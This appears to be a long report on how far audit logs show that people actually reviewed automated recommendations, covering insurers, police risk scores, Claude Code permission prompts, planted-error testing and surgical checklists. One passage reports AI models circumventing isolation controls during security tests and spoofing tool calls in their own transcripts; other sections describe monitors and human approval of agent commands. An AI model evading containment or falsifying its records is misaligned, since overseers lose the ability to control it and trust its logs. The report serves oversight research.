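Cigna also times the reviews that its doctors do one by one. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a former medical director, said that managers threatened to fire her unless she worked faster. Day had been catching errors in files that nurses had prepared, including one that listed a newborn's mother as the patient. A copy of the article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' organisation, gives some of the times on Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022, such as four minutes for a prior authorisation (approval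 before treatment). Cigna told the reporters that it expected thorough and independent reviews and did not let its doctors rubber-stamp nurses' recommendations.

Four minutes is harder to interpret than 1.2 seconds because it may be plenty for a simple request but far too little for a complicated one. If a manager has set a four-minute target, a log full of four-minute reviews mainly shows that doctors met the target.

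### Spain's risk scores for victims of domestic violence

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be attacked again. An officer enters the victim's answers to a questionnaire, and software calculates a risk level. According to the official *Datos estadísticos* (2026), there are now four levels, from low to extreme, and each comes with compulsory protection measures. An officer who accepts the calculated level therefore also accepts how much protection the victim gets.

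Spanish police are supposed to overrule the VioGén risk score if the evidence warrants it, but reportedly accept it about 95% of the time. The figure appears in at least three places. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives it as the share of cases in which officers keep the automatic result. A 2024 New York Times story, carried by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, attributes it to officials. A follow-up in The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), presents it as the newspaper's own finding. All three may well be repeating a single government count. According to Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), Eticas offered the ministry a free internal audit, but it never took place, so Eticas had to examine the system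 from outside.

Even if it is exact, the 95% agreement rate may overstate how readily officers defer to the score. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes officers as able to increase the score. If they can't lower it, an officer who thinks a score is too high must leave it unchanged, and the case counts as agreement. Officers also enter the answers used to calculate the score, so it already reflects much of what they know. Some mistakes happen before there is a score to review, such as when a question is ambiguous or is asked at a bad moment for the victim.

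The tool's quality could also explain some of the agreement. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, calls VioGén "among the best things available". But the best available tool can still be wrong about many individual women. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* reports that officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs. That would be automation bias, but an agreement rate alone can't confirm it.

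The killings are the most serious reason for concern. In a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 had a score of negligible or low risk. In November 2024, about 85% of the women with active cases had scores indicating little risk. If the scores had been no better than chance, roughly 83 of the 98 victims would have been in that group. The scores therefore seem to predict risk better than chance, although the two figures cover different periods. Police protection may also have prevented killings among women with higher scores, which would make the scores look less accurate than they were.

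None of this shows how officers reviewed the 55 low scores. To find out, an auditor would need to know what each officer had learned about the case and whether it should have led to a higher level. A risk score also can't be judged right or wrong the way an income figure can. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 14% of women with a low score reported further harm, but those scores weren't necessarily mistakes that a careful officer would have corrected.

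Later outcomes can even make a good override look bad. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) points out that the data on such cases usually omit what the police did. Suppose an officer raises a woman's score, she receives regular patrols, and no further attack follows. If the data don't include the patrols, the officer appears to have raised the score needlessly.

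Spain announced a revised system, VioGén 2, in January 2025, with a new protocol dated 15 January (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, *Instrucción 1/2025*, 2025). The software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and the police must enter more information about her. Officials called this a long-planned update and said that VioGén had helped police departments with limited resources to protect women and reduce repeat attacks. Better information may improve the scores, but it gives officers no new reason to question them. VioGén will probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act's oversight duties for such systems don't apply until December 2027.

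### Polish job seekers and Spanish robbery reports

Poland's employment advisers changed the automated result even less often than the Spanish police did. Jędrzej Niklas, who researched the system that sorted job seekers into three categories, reported in 2019 that advisers had questioned fewer than one in 100 of its decisions. If the system put only 5% of job seekers in the wrong category, then by the agreement formula the advisers corrected at most a fifth of the errors.

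Advisers may have noticed mistakes despite the low rate. In the offices where managers prohibited overrides, an adviser who spotted every error but changed none would have left the same log as one who never read the results.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling system in 2018 because its rules should have been in an act of parliament instead of a ministerial regulation. The government ended the profiling in 2019. The ruling did not depend on how carefully advisers had reviewed the results.

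The published counts for VeriPol, software that Spain's National Police formerly used to detect false robbery reports, don't even show how often officers overrode it. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) cites a University of Valencia report that the police analysed 3,762 complaints with the tool in 2022 and determined 511 of them, or 14%, to be false. These figures give the officers' conclusions but not the software's recommendations, so the officers may have followed VeriPol every time or overruled it in hundreds of cases. The report also criticised the lack of a protocol for using the tool, so it would be hard to say what a proper review should have involved.

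### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Companies that make AI agents have far more detailed records of their users. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. For most of its history, it asked permission by default before doing either. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

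Anthropic suspects that many users click through the prompts reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Either could explain the 97%, just as careful and careless reviewers can both produce 97% agreement in the benefits office. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as Anthropic did in an experiment with paid testers.

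The rejected plans show that people who nearly always approve one kind of request don't approve everything. A plan proposes what to build, so a user may reject it without finding a mistake, because they have changed their mind or want a different approach, whereas a command to list the files in a folder leaves little to disagree with. The rejections are therefore not enough to conclude that people read plans but not commands.

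The 97% also covers only the prompts that users saw, so it leaves out actions that ran without one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. About 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

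Whether a command run in bypass mode, which turns off approval prompts, counts as a skipped review depends on who required the review. A freelancer who uses it on their own computer breaks no promise. If a company's written policy requires developers to approve every command, then every command in a bypass-mode session is a skipped review, and the company can detect this from the settings without analysing anyone's behaviour.

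Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier, undated article, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. The increase from 93% to 97% means that the share users rejected fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently. The company published both figures to explain why it was building an automated check to replace most of the prompts, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of manual approval. In August 2026 it began making that check the default.

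### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is a stretch of work that begins with a user's message). Approvals alone may therefore understate how much experienced users oversee Claude.

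Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms of the European Commission's white paper, experienced users have moved from approving actions beforehand to monitoring them with the power to stop them. A log check designed to look for prior approval would report thousands of missing approvals from people who may have been watching closely.

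The interruptions are only moderate evidence that users were overseeing Claude. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because users had already received enough help. Claude assigned these categories, and the researchers couldn't check them because privacy rules prevented them from reading the conversations. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after 20, so some of the change in behavior with experience could come from who stays rather than from what they learn.

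Fewer interventions don't always mean less oversight. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so there was probably less to correct.

The study also examined agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. This could mean that people check less when checking is harder. However, Anthropic sees only the requests that reach its models, and a customer's staff may review the result later in software that Anthropic can't observe. An AI supplier therefore can't prove from its own logs that a deployer skipped its reviews.

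Public records of coding sessions have a similar limitation. In the collection that SyFI TraceLab analysed, the median wait before a user's next message was 120 seconds with Claude and 59 seconds with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. This difference doesn't show that Claude's users read more carefully, because the wait includes anything the user did in the meantime, and the two groups may have had different tasks and received answers of different lengths.

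### Code merged without comment or change

After a person approves an AI agent's command, the finished code change should also go through code review. Even before AI agents became common, this review was often hard to detect. Gön and colleagues found no comments in the reviews of 64.7% of changes.

For AI-written code, the closest published data are on how often projects accepted changes without revision. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) examined 567 changes that developers had produced with Claude Code and proposed to 157 open-source projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of them. They merged 54.9% of the accepted changes as submitted and the rest only after revisions, for example to fix bugs or to follow the project's own standards.

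Someone may still have read a change that was accepted without modification. The developer who proposed it may have corrected Claude's work beforehand, and a maintainer may have read it and found nothing wrong. Nearly half of the accepted changes were revised because of something a person noticed or an automatic test flagged, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that projects accept AI-written changes unchecked. These were open-source projects whose work anyone can inspect, so companies with private code could be stricter or laxer.

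Surveys don't establish how many code changes go in without review. Voss cites one from early 2026 in which the median respondent reported spending 11.4 hours a week reviewing AI-generated code and 9.8 hours writing new code. The respondents came from the newsletters and client networks of the firm that ran the survey, and the hours are their own estimates. These estimates indicate that many developers regard review as a large part of their job.

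### Reviewers who often disagree

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-protection hotline see a risk score from software and decide whether the county should investigate a family. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the workers disagreed with the score about a third of the time. They were therefore not accepting the scores automatically, but their disagreement could reflect poor judgement or a poor tool.

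For a time, a software fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers had seen with the correct ones. Workers still followed some of the wrong scores, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. This is unusually good field evidence that reviewers used information of their own, since they could hardly have told wrong scores from right ones by skimming the screen.

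Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions from the same hotline and found that the workers had reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children to 9%, from the 20% that following the algorithm alone would have produced. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) quotes their explanation that workers made "holistic risk assessments" and adjusted for the tool's limitations. It also mentions that human discretion had the opposite effect in Virginia, where judges who used a risk tool sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

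*Ghosting the Machine* is an interview study of Pennsylvania judges, most of whom ignored a tool for predicting reoffending. A judge who never looks at the tool's prediction will still often reach the same conclusion. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that the reviewer saw the recommendation.

### How the cases compare

The table sorts the main cases by what their records support. The last column names a record that would help to settle the question.

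| Case | Public figure | Most reasonable reading | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx denials | 1.2 seconds on average; 121,000 denials by one doctor in two months | Skipped reviews | The access log for patient files |
| Claude Code with prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions | Skipped reviews, but only where someone required approval | The employer's written policy |
| Claude Code prompts | 97% approved | Suggests rubber-stamping; harmless commands could also explain it | Which of the approved commands were dangerous |
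| Polish job seekers | Fewer than 1 in 100 results questioned | Suggests rubber-stamping, in some offices on managers' orders | Local instructions, and a sample that someone checked independently |
| VioGén | 95% of scores accepted | Ambiguous | What the officer knew beyond the questionnaire |
| Experienced Claude Code users | Full auto-approval in over 40% of sessions; interruptions in 9% of turns | Ambiguous; possibly a different form of oversight | Whether users interrupted when Claude made a mistake |
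| Allegheny County hotline | Disagreement in about a third of cases | Real review in many cases | Reasons for each departure |

Only the Cigna figures come close to showing on their own whether review took place, because nobody can read a patient's file in ten seconds, however good the software is. Reviewers who do read every file could still accept any share of the recommendations. An investigator who can obtain only a few numbers from a deployer should therefore usually ask for the cases per reviewer and the hours worked before the agreement rate.

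The table can't show how common each kind of review is. Journalists look for failures, and Anthropic published its approval rates while explaining a change to its product. Reporters have little reason to cover an office whose reviewers catch most errors, and an office may not know that its reviewers miss every error if it has never counted.

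## Planting known errors in the review queue

The benefits office can measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by adding cases with a known wrong recommendation to the queue.

US regulators already require such tests in other fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how software adds fictitious weapons to airport screeners' live X-ray images, and how clinical laboratories have to analyse samples with known but undisclosed results. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want AI companies to run similar tests on the staff who review AI agents' work. Companies already plant flaws to test the software that monitors their agents, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what that software flags. At Anthropic, reviewers read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts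 the software flags each week.

### The procedure

The office could run the test in six steps:

1. **Choose the errors.** Collect real mistakes from successful appeals and confirmed overrides, and pick several kinds.
2. **Build the cases.** Copy closed files, give the claimants invented identities, and attach a wrong recommendation to refuse.
3. **Block the outcome.** Make sure that no notice goes out and no payment stops, whatever the reviewer decides.
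4. **Insert them.** Add about 20 a month to the 1,000 ordinary cases, at random times and for random reviewers.
5. **Score them.** Apply a rule written down beforehand for what counts as a catch.
6. **Debrief.** Show reviewers the errors afterwards and ask how they worked.

Each planted error needs a clear right answer, which rules out questions of judgement such as whether someone made "reasonable efforts" to find work. Some errors should be omissions, such as a recommendation that ignores a dependent child listed in the file. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and the seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. People may do better than these systems, but they can also easily miss omissions.

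Making test cases look real takes work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center's quality team, which is separate from the laboratories, submits invented cases as if they came from the police. The team aims for 5% of each section's normal casework. Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the laboratories completed 901 such cases, and analysts recognised 51 of them. Some had handwriting too neat for a police officer, others arrived together with consecutive case numbers, and one included a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. In the benefits office, an odd claim number or a claimant with no earlier letters could reveal a test.

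The office should never plant an error in a live claim. A real person would lose the benefit if the reviewer missed it, and the claim might be delayed even if the reviewer caught it. Using copied files avoids this, but the office still has to make sure the copies don't trigger real letters or payments. The quality team can list the planted cases in a file that reviewers can't open and that the mailing and payment systems check before sending anything. Before planting any errors, the team should use a dummy case to test that these systems block letters and payments. It also has to keep planted cases out of the office's statistics and any data used to retrain the AI. Houston has a similar problem with invented suspects, so it searches their fingerprints only in a local database, not in the state or federal ones.

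A careful reviewer may phone the claimant in a planted case, so someone has to answer the call. In Houston, the quality team tells the police officers named on test requests about the test in advance, so that they don't give it away if an analyst calls.

Before each month starts, the quality team should send an outside auditor a hash of the list of planted errors. Otherwise the office could later remove errors that reviewers missed from the list, or claim that a real wrongful refusal was a test.

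Under the simplest scoring rule, a reviewer catches a planted error by overriding the recommendation and giving a reason that identifies the error. Returning the file with a question about the error could also count, if the office includes that in the rule in advance. The office should record overrides for unrelated reasons separately, because if they counted as catches, a reviewer who overrode everything would score 100%.

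### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on people approving Claude Code's actions and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

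Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). The table combines the two results.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Combining the testers' refusals with auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

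With so many testers, the 95% interval for the 13.6% is narrow, from about 12% to 16%. The test setting creates more uncertainty than chance does. Testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have approved commands that they would refuse at work. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made them more likely to refuse. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

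The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people pay less attention as they approve more prompts. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Placing the dangerous command at random would help distinguish these explanations, but Anthropic's article doesn't state whether the vendor did so.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study in the article announcing auto mode as the new default, and a low score for human reviewers supports that decision. The article doesn't give the full set of commands or report how often testers and auto mode refused safe ones. Anthropic's data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However,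 an AI model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. An independent group would need to repeat the experiment with developers working on their own code.

People did much better in a browser game with a similar task. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on more than 40,000 plays in which people approved or denied an AI agent's commands against the clock. Players missed about a third of the threats overall and 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. But the game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Mistaken refusals also matter. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

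### False weapons in baggage images

Airports plant errors during ordinary baggage screening with a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of the bags. When the screener sees something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

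Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Each projection was a false threat that software added to the image of a bag, and 2.9% of bags received one. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught a smaller share of these items (79%) than of the projected ones, but those who did better on projections also did better in covert tests. The projections therefore helped to identify stronger and weaker screeners, even though they overstated how many real threats screeners would find.

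Real threats are much rarer than projected ones, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, while their ability to tell targets from other items doesn't reliably change. A caseworker who expects nearly every recommendation to be right might similarly want stronger evidence before overriding one, although searching an image is a different task from reading a file.

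A test in which a third of the cases were wrong would therefore overstate the catch rate. Even a low planting rate has some effect. If the AI is wrong in 20 of the office's 1,000 cases, planting 20 more errors doubles the number in the queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters on a screen. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, followed by feedback, the students also found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials. But when students had to look for both T and O and the extra trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. If the office planted only outdated income figures, its reviewers might get better at spotting those but not at noticing a missing child.

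Extra vigilance is good for claimants as long as it doesn't lead to careless overrides. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which bursts of frequent targets raised detection but also false alarms. The office's measured catch rate applies to a queue with planted errors, and it may fall if the office stops planting them.

Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback may lead airport screeners to wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that its image contains no projection. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision made people even less willing to report rare targets. A monthly debrief is probably safer for the benefits office, although there is little research on delayed feedback.

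### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose that reviewers catch 16 of the first month's 20 planted errors. The observed rate is 80%, but another 20 cases could easily have given 70% or 90%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, shows how far the true rate may lie from the observed one. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of planted errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

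[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 58% to 92%. An office with a pass mark of 80% can't tell from this result whether its reviewers meet it. Catching 80 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%, which still includes the pass mark. Catching 90 of 100 would give 83% to 94%, so the office could be fairly confident that its reviewers meet the mark.

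The same uncertainty applies to estimates of harm. If the AI makes 50 real errors in a month and reviewers catch them at the rate they caught the 20 planted ones, they miss about 10. The limits of the interval give a range of 4 to 21 wrongful refusals.

To show that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of errors, the office needs them to catch about 60 planted errors without a miss, which takes three months of testing. If the true miss rate were 5%, the probability of catching all n planted errors would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. A single miss raises the requirement to 93. As a rule of thumb, after n planted errors without a miss, the upper limit for the miss rate is about 3/n.

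These calculations assume that planted errors are caught independently and at the same rate, so the office should also check which reviewer missed each one. With five reviewers, each gets about four planted errors a month. The four misses might be spread over four people, or one reviewer might have missed all four. A reviewer with an 80% catch rate would miss four out of four only about once in 600 months, so that result would justify further testing even though it rests on only four cases.

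Smaller differences between reviewers take much longer to establish. Even someone with a catch rate of 90% has a 34% chance of missing at least one of four planted errors. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, it took roughly 100 projections per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 projections, depending on the period. At four planted errors a month, a benefits reviewer would need more than two years to get to 100.

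### Easy and recognisable errors

Planting more errors makes the estimated catch rate more precise, but it doesn't correct the estimate if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones. Suppose ten of the 20 planted errors are outdated income figures and ten are omissions, and reviewers catch all ten income errors but only six omissions. The overall catch rate is 80%. If 80% of the AI's real errors are omissions and the rest are outdated income figures, the expected catch rate in ordinary work is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. The office should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error, and calculate the overall rate by weighting them by how often each kind occurs in practice.

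A test that nearly everyone passes is also a poor way to find out who needs help. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, projected threats became easier for screeners, perhaps because they had seen the same images before. As that happened, the differences between their scores shrank, and the number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over four years. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. The office could do the same with its planted errors.

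Reviewers may also catch a planted error because they recognise the case as a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged 34% to contain visible flaws or unrealistic scenes, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a later experiment, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers found that threats poorly aligned with the other items in a bag were easier to detect. The overall effect was small. They estimate that without these misalignments, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

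The office can ask reviewers to report any case they suspect is a test and to explain why. It can then leave correctly identified tests out of the catch rate. If reviewers recognised four of the 20 cases and caught all four, the catch rate for the rest would be 12 of 16, or 75%. Houston rewards analysts with a coffee-shop gift card for each test they identify and fines them a dollar for each wrong guess. This helps the quality team improve its cases, but Hundl and colleagues say it also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. A benefits office might prefer to collect the reports without a prize, so that reviewers spend their time looking for errors instead of tests.

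### Consent and fairness to reviewers

Before the programme starts, the office should tell reviewers and their representatives roughly how often it will plant errors, who will see individual results and what it will do with them. It should not reveal which cases are planted. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, forensic analysts may behave differently in tests that they recognise than in routine work, which can inflate their accuracy. A general announcement may make reviewers more careful with every case, but it carries less of that risk than identifying the tests.

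Anthropic's testers had signed up for a study, but employees can't easily opt out of a test at work, so the office should limit how it uses the results to protect them. Because each reviewer sees few planted errors, missing one should lead to a conversation and perhaps to more test cases, but not to a warning or a lower bonus. Many European airports require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to take more training and pass a test before they return to screening. A similar rule would be hard to justify for a reviewer who sees only four planted cases a month.

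The debrief should cover the working conditions as well as the person. If four reviewers missed the same omission because the software hides the list of dependants behind a second tab, the office should change the screen. In Houston, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint processing on a test case, and the laboratory responded by adding another check. Managers should also allow time for the planted cases so that real claimants don't get less attention. At six minutes each, 20 cases a month add two hours of reading.

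If reviewers catch only six of ten planted omissions, the office has good reason to believe that it has wrongly refused real claimants because of the same kind of error. It should search its earlier refusals for such errors and correct any it finds.

### Blind re-review of ordinary cases

Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch the mistakes the quality team thought of. To learn what the AI gets wrong, the office also needs to re-examine ordinary cases. In a blind re-review, a second caseworker decides a random sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two decisions differ, a third person examines the file. The office can then correct any refusal that was wrong.

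In a similar check at Houston's firearms section, a second examiner studies the same bullets or cartridge cases without seeing the first examiner's conclusions. In eight of 40 such checks, the two disagreed on at least one item and had to consult each other. They reached a common conclusion every time, so the disagreements may have reflected difficult judgements as much as mistakes. The benefits office should likewise separate disagreements about "reasonable efforts" from misread payslips.

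Re-review alone is a poor way to measure the catch rate, because missed errors are rare. Suppose reviewers followed 970 of 1,000 recommendations and correctly overrode the other 30. If a re-review of 100 of the 970 finds two wrongful refusals, the 95% interval for the number of wrongful refusals among all 970 runs from about 5 to 68. The catch rate is the 30 caught errors divided by all errors, caught and missed, so it could be anywhere from 31% to 85%. Re-reviewing 100 cases also takes ten hours, compared with two for 20 planted errors.

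Planted errors and re-review work best together. The wrongful refusals found in re-review provide realistic material for the next planted errors, and over several months they show how much weight each kind of error should get. Planted errors can also test the re-review. A second caseworker with the same training may overlook the same missing document as the first, and the two decisions would then agree although both were wrong. The office can measure how often this happens by including a few planted cases in the re-review sample.

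## What a log cannot prove, and what other evidence can

Planted errors and blind re-review show how well reviewers do across many cases. But if the log shows that nobody opened a claimant's file, the claimant and the reviewer who appears to be at fault both want to know what happened in that case. How well the office can answer them depends on how closely its records match the work that was done. Hospitals have measured how closely the two match for the safety checklist that surgical teams must go through in every operation.

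### Ticked boxes in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization introduced the surgical safety checklist in 2008. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia (the sign-in), before the first incision (the time-out) and before the patient leaves the room (the sign-out). At each pause, staff read out and confirm items such as the patient's identity and the expected blood loss.

Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, studied a children's hospital that reported 100% compliance with its checklist. According to a summary of the results in *Effectiveness and meaningful use of paediatric surgical safety checklists* (Lagoo, Lopushinsky and colleagues, 2017), observers watched 142 operations over seven weeks and never saw a team complete every item due before the incision. Teams completed an average of four of the 13 items, and only four teams completed more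 than half. But 97% of the teams did hold a time-out. The hospital's figure was therefore close to the share of teams that paused, but it greatly overstated how much of the checklist they completed.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared patient records with video of the same 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room. According to the records, the teams completed 89% of the items. According to the video, they completed 47%. The gap varied greatly between items:

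| Item | Operations with the item ticked in the record | Operations with the item heard on video |
|---|---|---|
| Operation confirmed at the time-out | 45 | 45 |
| Patient's identity confirmed at the sign-in | 39 | 45 |
| Need for antibiotics discussed | 31 | 5 |
| Pulse oximeter checked | 36 | 1 |
| Team members introduced | 43 | 3 |

Part of the gap arises because the researchers credited an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff did check the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but they rarely said so. They also counted the instruments and sponges in every operation, though often too early to be credited. Crediting these three checks in every operation where the team held the relevant pause would raise the video figure by only about nine percentage points. Teams may have dealt with other items silently too, but introductions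 have to be spoken.

The records also contained the opposite mistake. In six operations, the video shows an identity check that was not ticked. Lagoo and colleagues describe a study of 48 children's operations in which teams carried out the sign-in aloud in 95% of cases but documented it in only 79%.

*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same gap as in Copenhagen. In 212 procedures at a Belgian hospital, teams reported completing 95.5% of the time-out items, but the video showed that they completed 46.8%. Both studies used the same commercial recording system, whose maker benefits from such results, but the observers in the children's hospital found an even larger gap.

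These figures don't carry over directly to the benefits office. In Copenhagen, one nurse ticks all the boxes, including those for checks that colleagues should make, whereas Reviewer 12 ticks a box about their own work and should know whether it is true. The hospital records were also fairly reliable about whether a pause took place at all, which gives attestations some support. An office could reasonably trust a tick for "I dealt with this case" more than one for "I compared the recommendation with the evidence".

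Entries that software makes itself remove only part of this limit, because they can't show what the reviewer compared.

### Work outside the system

A review done by phone or on paper can look skipped, just as silence made the oximeter checks in Copenhagen look skipped. Janssen points out that even a log designed to trace where information came from can miss a person who carries it from one screen to another.

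The office could reply that if a review isn't in the log, it didn't happen. It is fair to hold the office to this rule, because it promised the review and chose the software, and a claimant can't check a phone call that left no record. But disciplining reviewers under the same rule would be unfair to those who made such calls, and would punish some of the office's most careful staff.

Logging can remove this limit where the other work is also done on a computer. For example, the office can add the access log of a separate archive or its phone system's call list. These logs still don't record what a reviewer read on paper, said in conversation or recalled from memory.

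### Intact records that are false or incomplete

A hash chain or signature can show that nobody has changed a record since the software made it. Kainan and Hershman note that a valid signature doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact, and that signing doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the record.

Suppose reviewer 12 leaves the desk without logging out, and a trainee uses the computer to refuse six claims. Each row in the log has the right time and a valid signature, but lists reviewer 12 instead of the trainee. Or suppose a software fault drops 12 of 1,000 decisions before the system signs them. The other 988 records all still pass verification.

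AI agents that can write to their own records could also falsify them. In July 2026, OpenAI models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them during internal security tests. An independent review, cited by Kainan and Hershman, found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Kainan and Hershman recommend storing session logs where the agent can't reach them. The benefits office's AI only issues recommendations, so it has less opportunity to tamper with its logs, but it makes sense to keep them out of reach of reviewers and administrators too.

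Tamper-evidence can't ensure that an entry is true, but it is still worth having because it limits when somebody can lie. If reviewer 12 wants a false entry in case 0417, they have to make it at 09:20, before anyone knows whether the claimant will appeal. Without protection, the office could wait for the appeal and then change the record in its favor without being detected. Better logging can also expose many missing records, which are easier to find than false ones. If the mailing company delivered 1,000 refusals and the office holds 988 decisions, 12 are missing.

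### The Post Office and its own records

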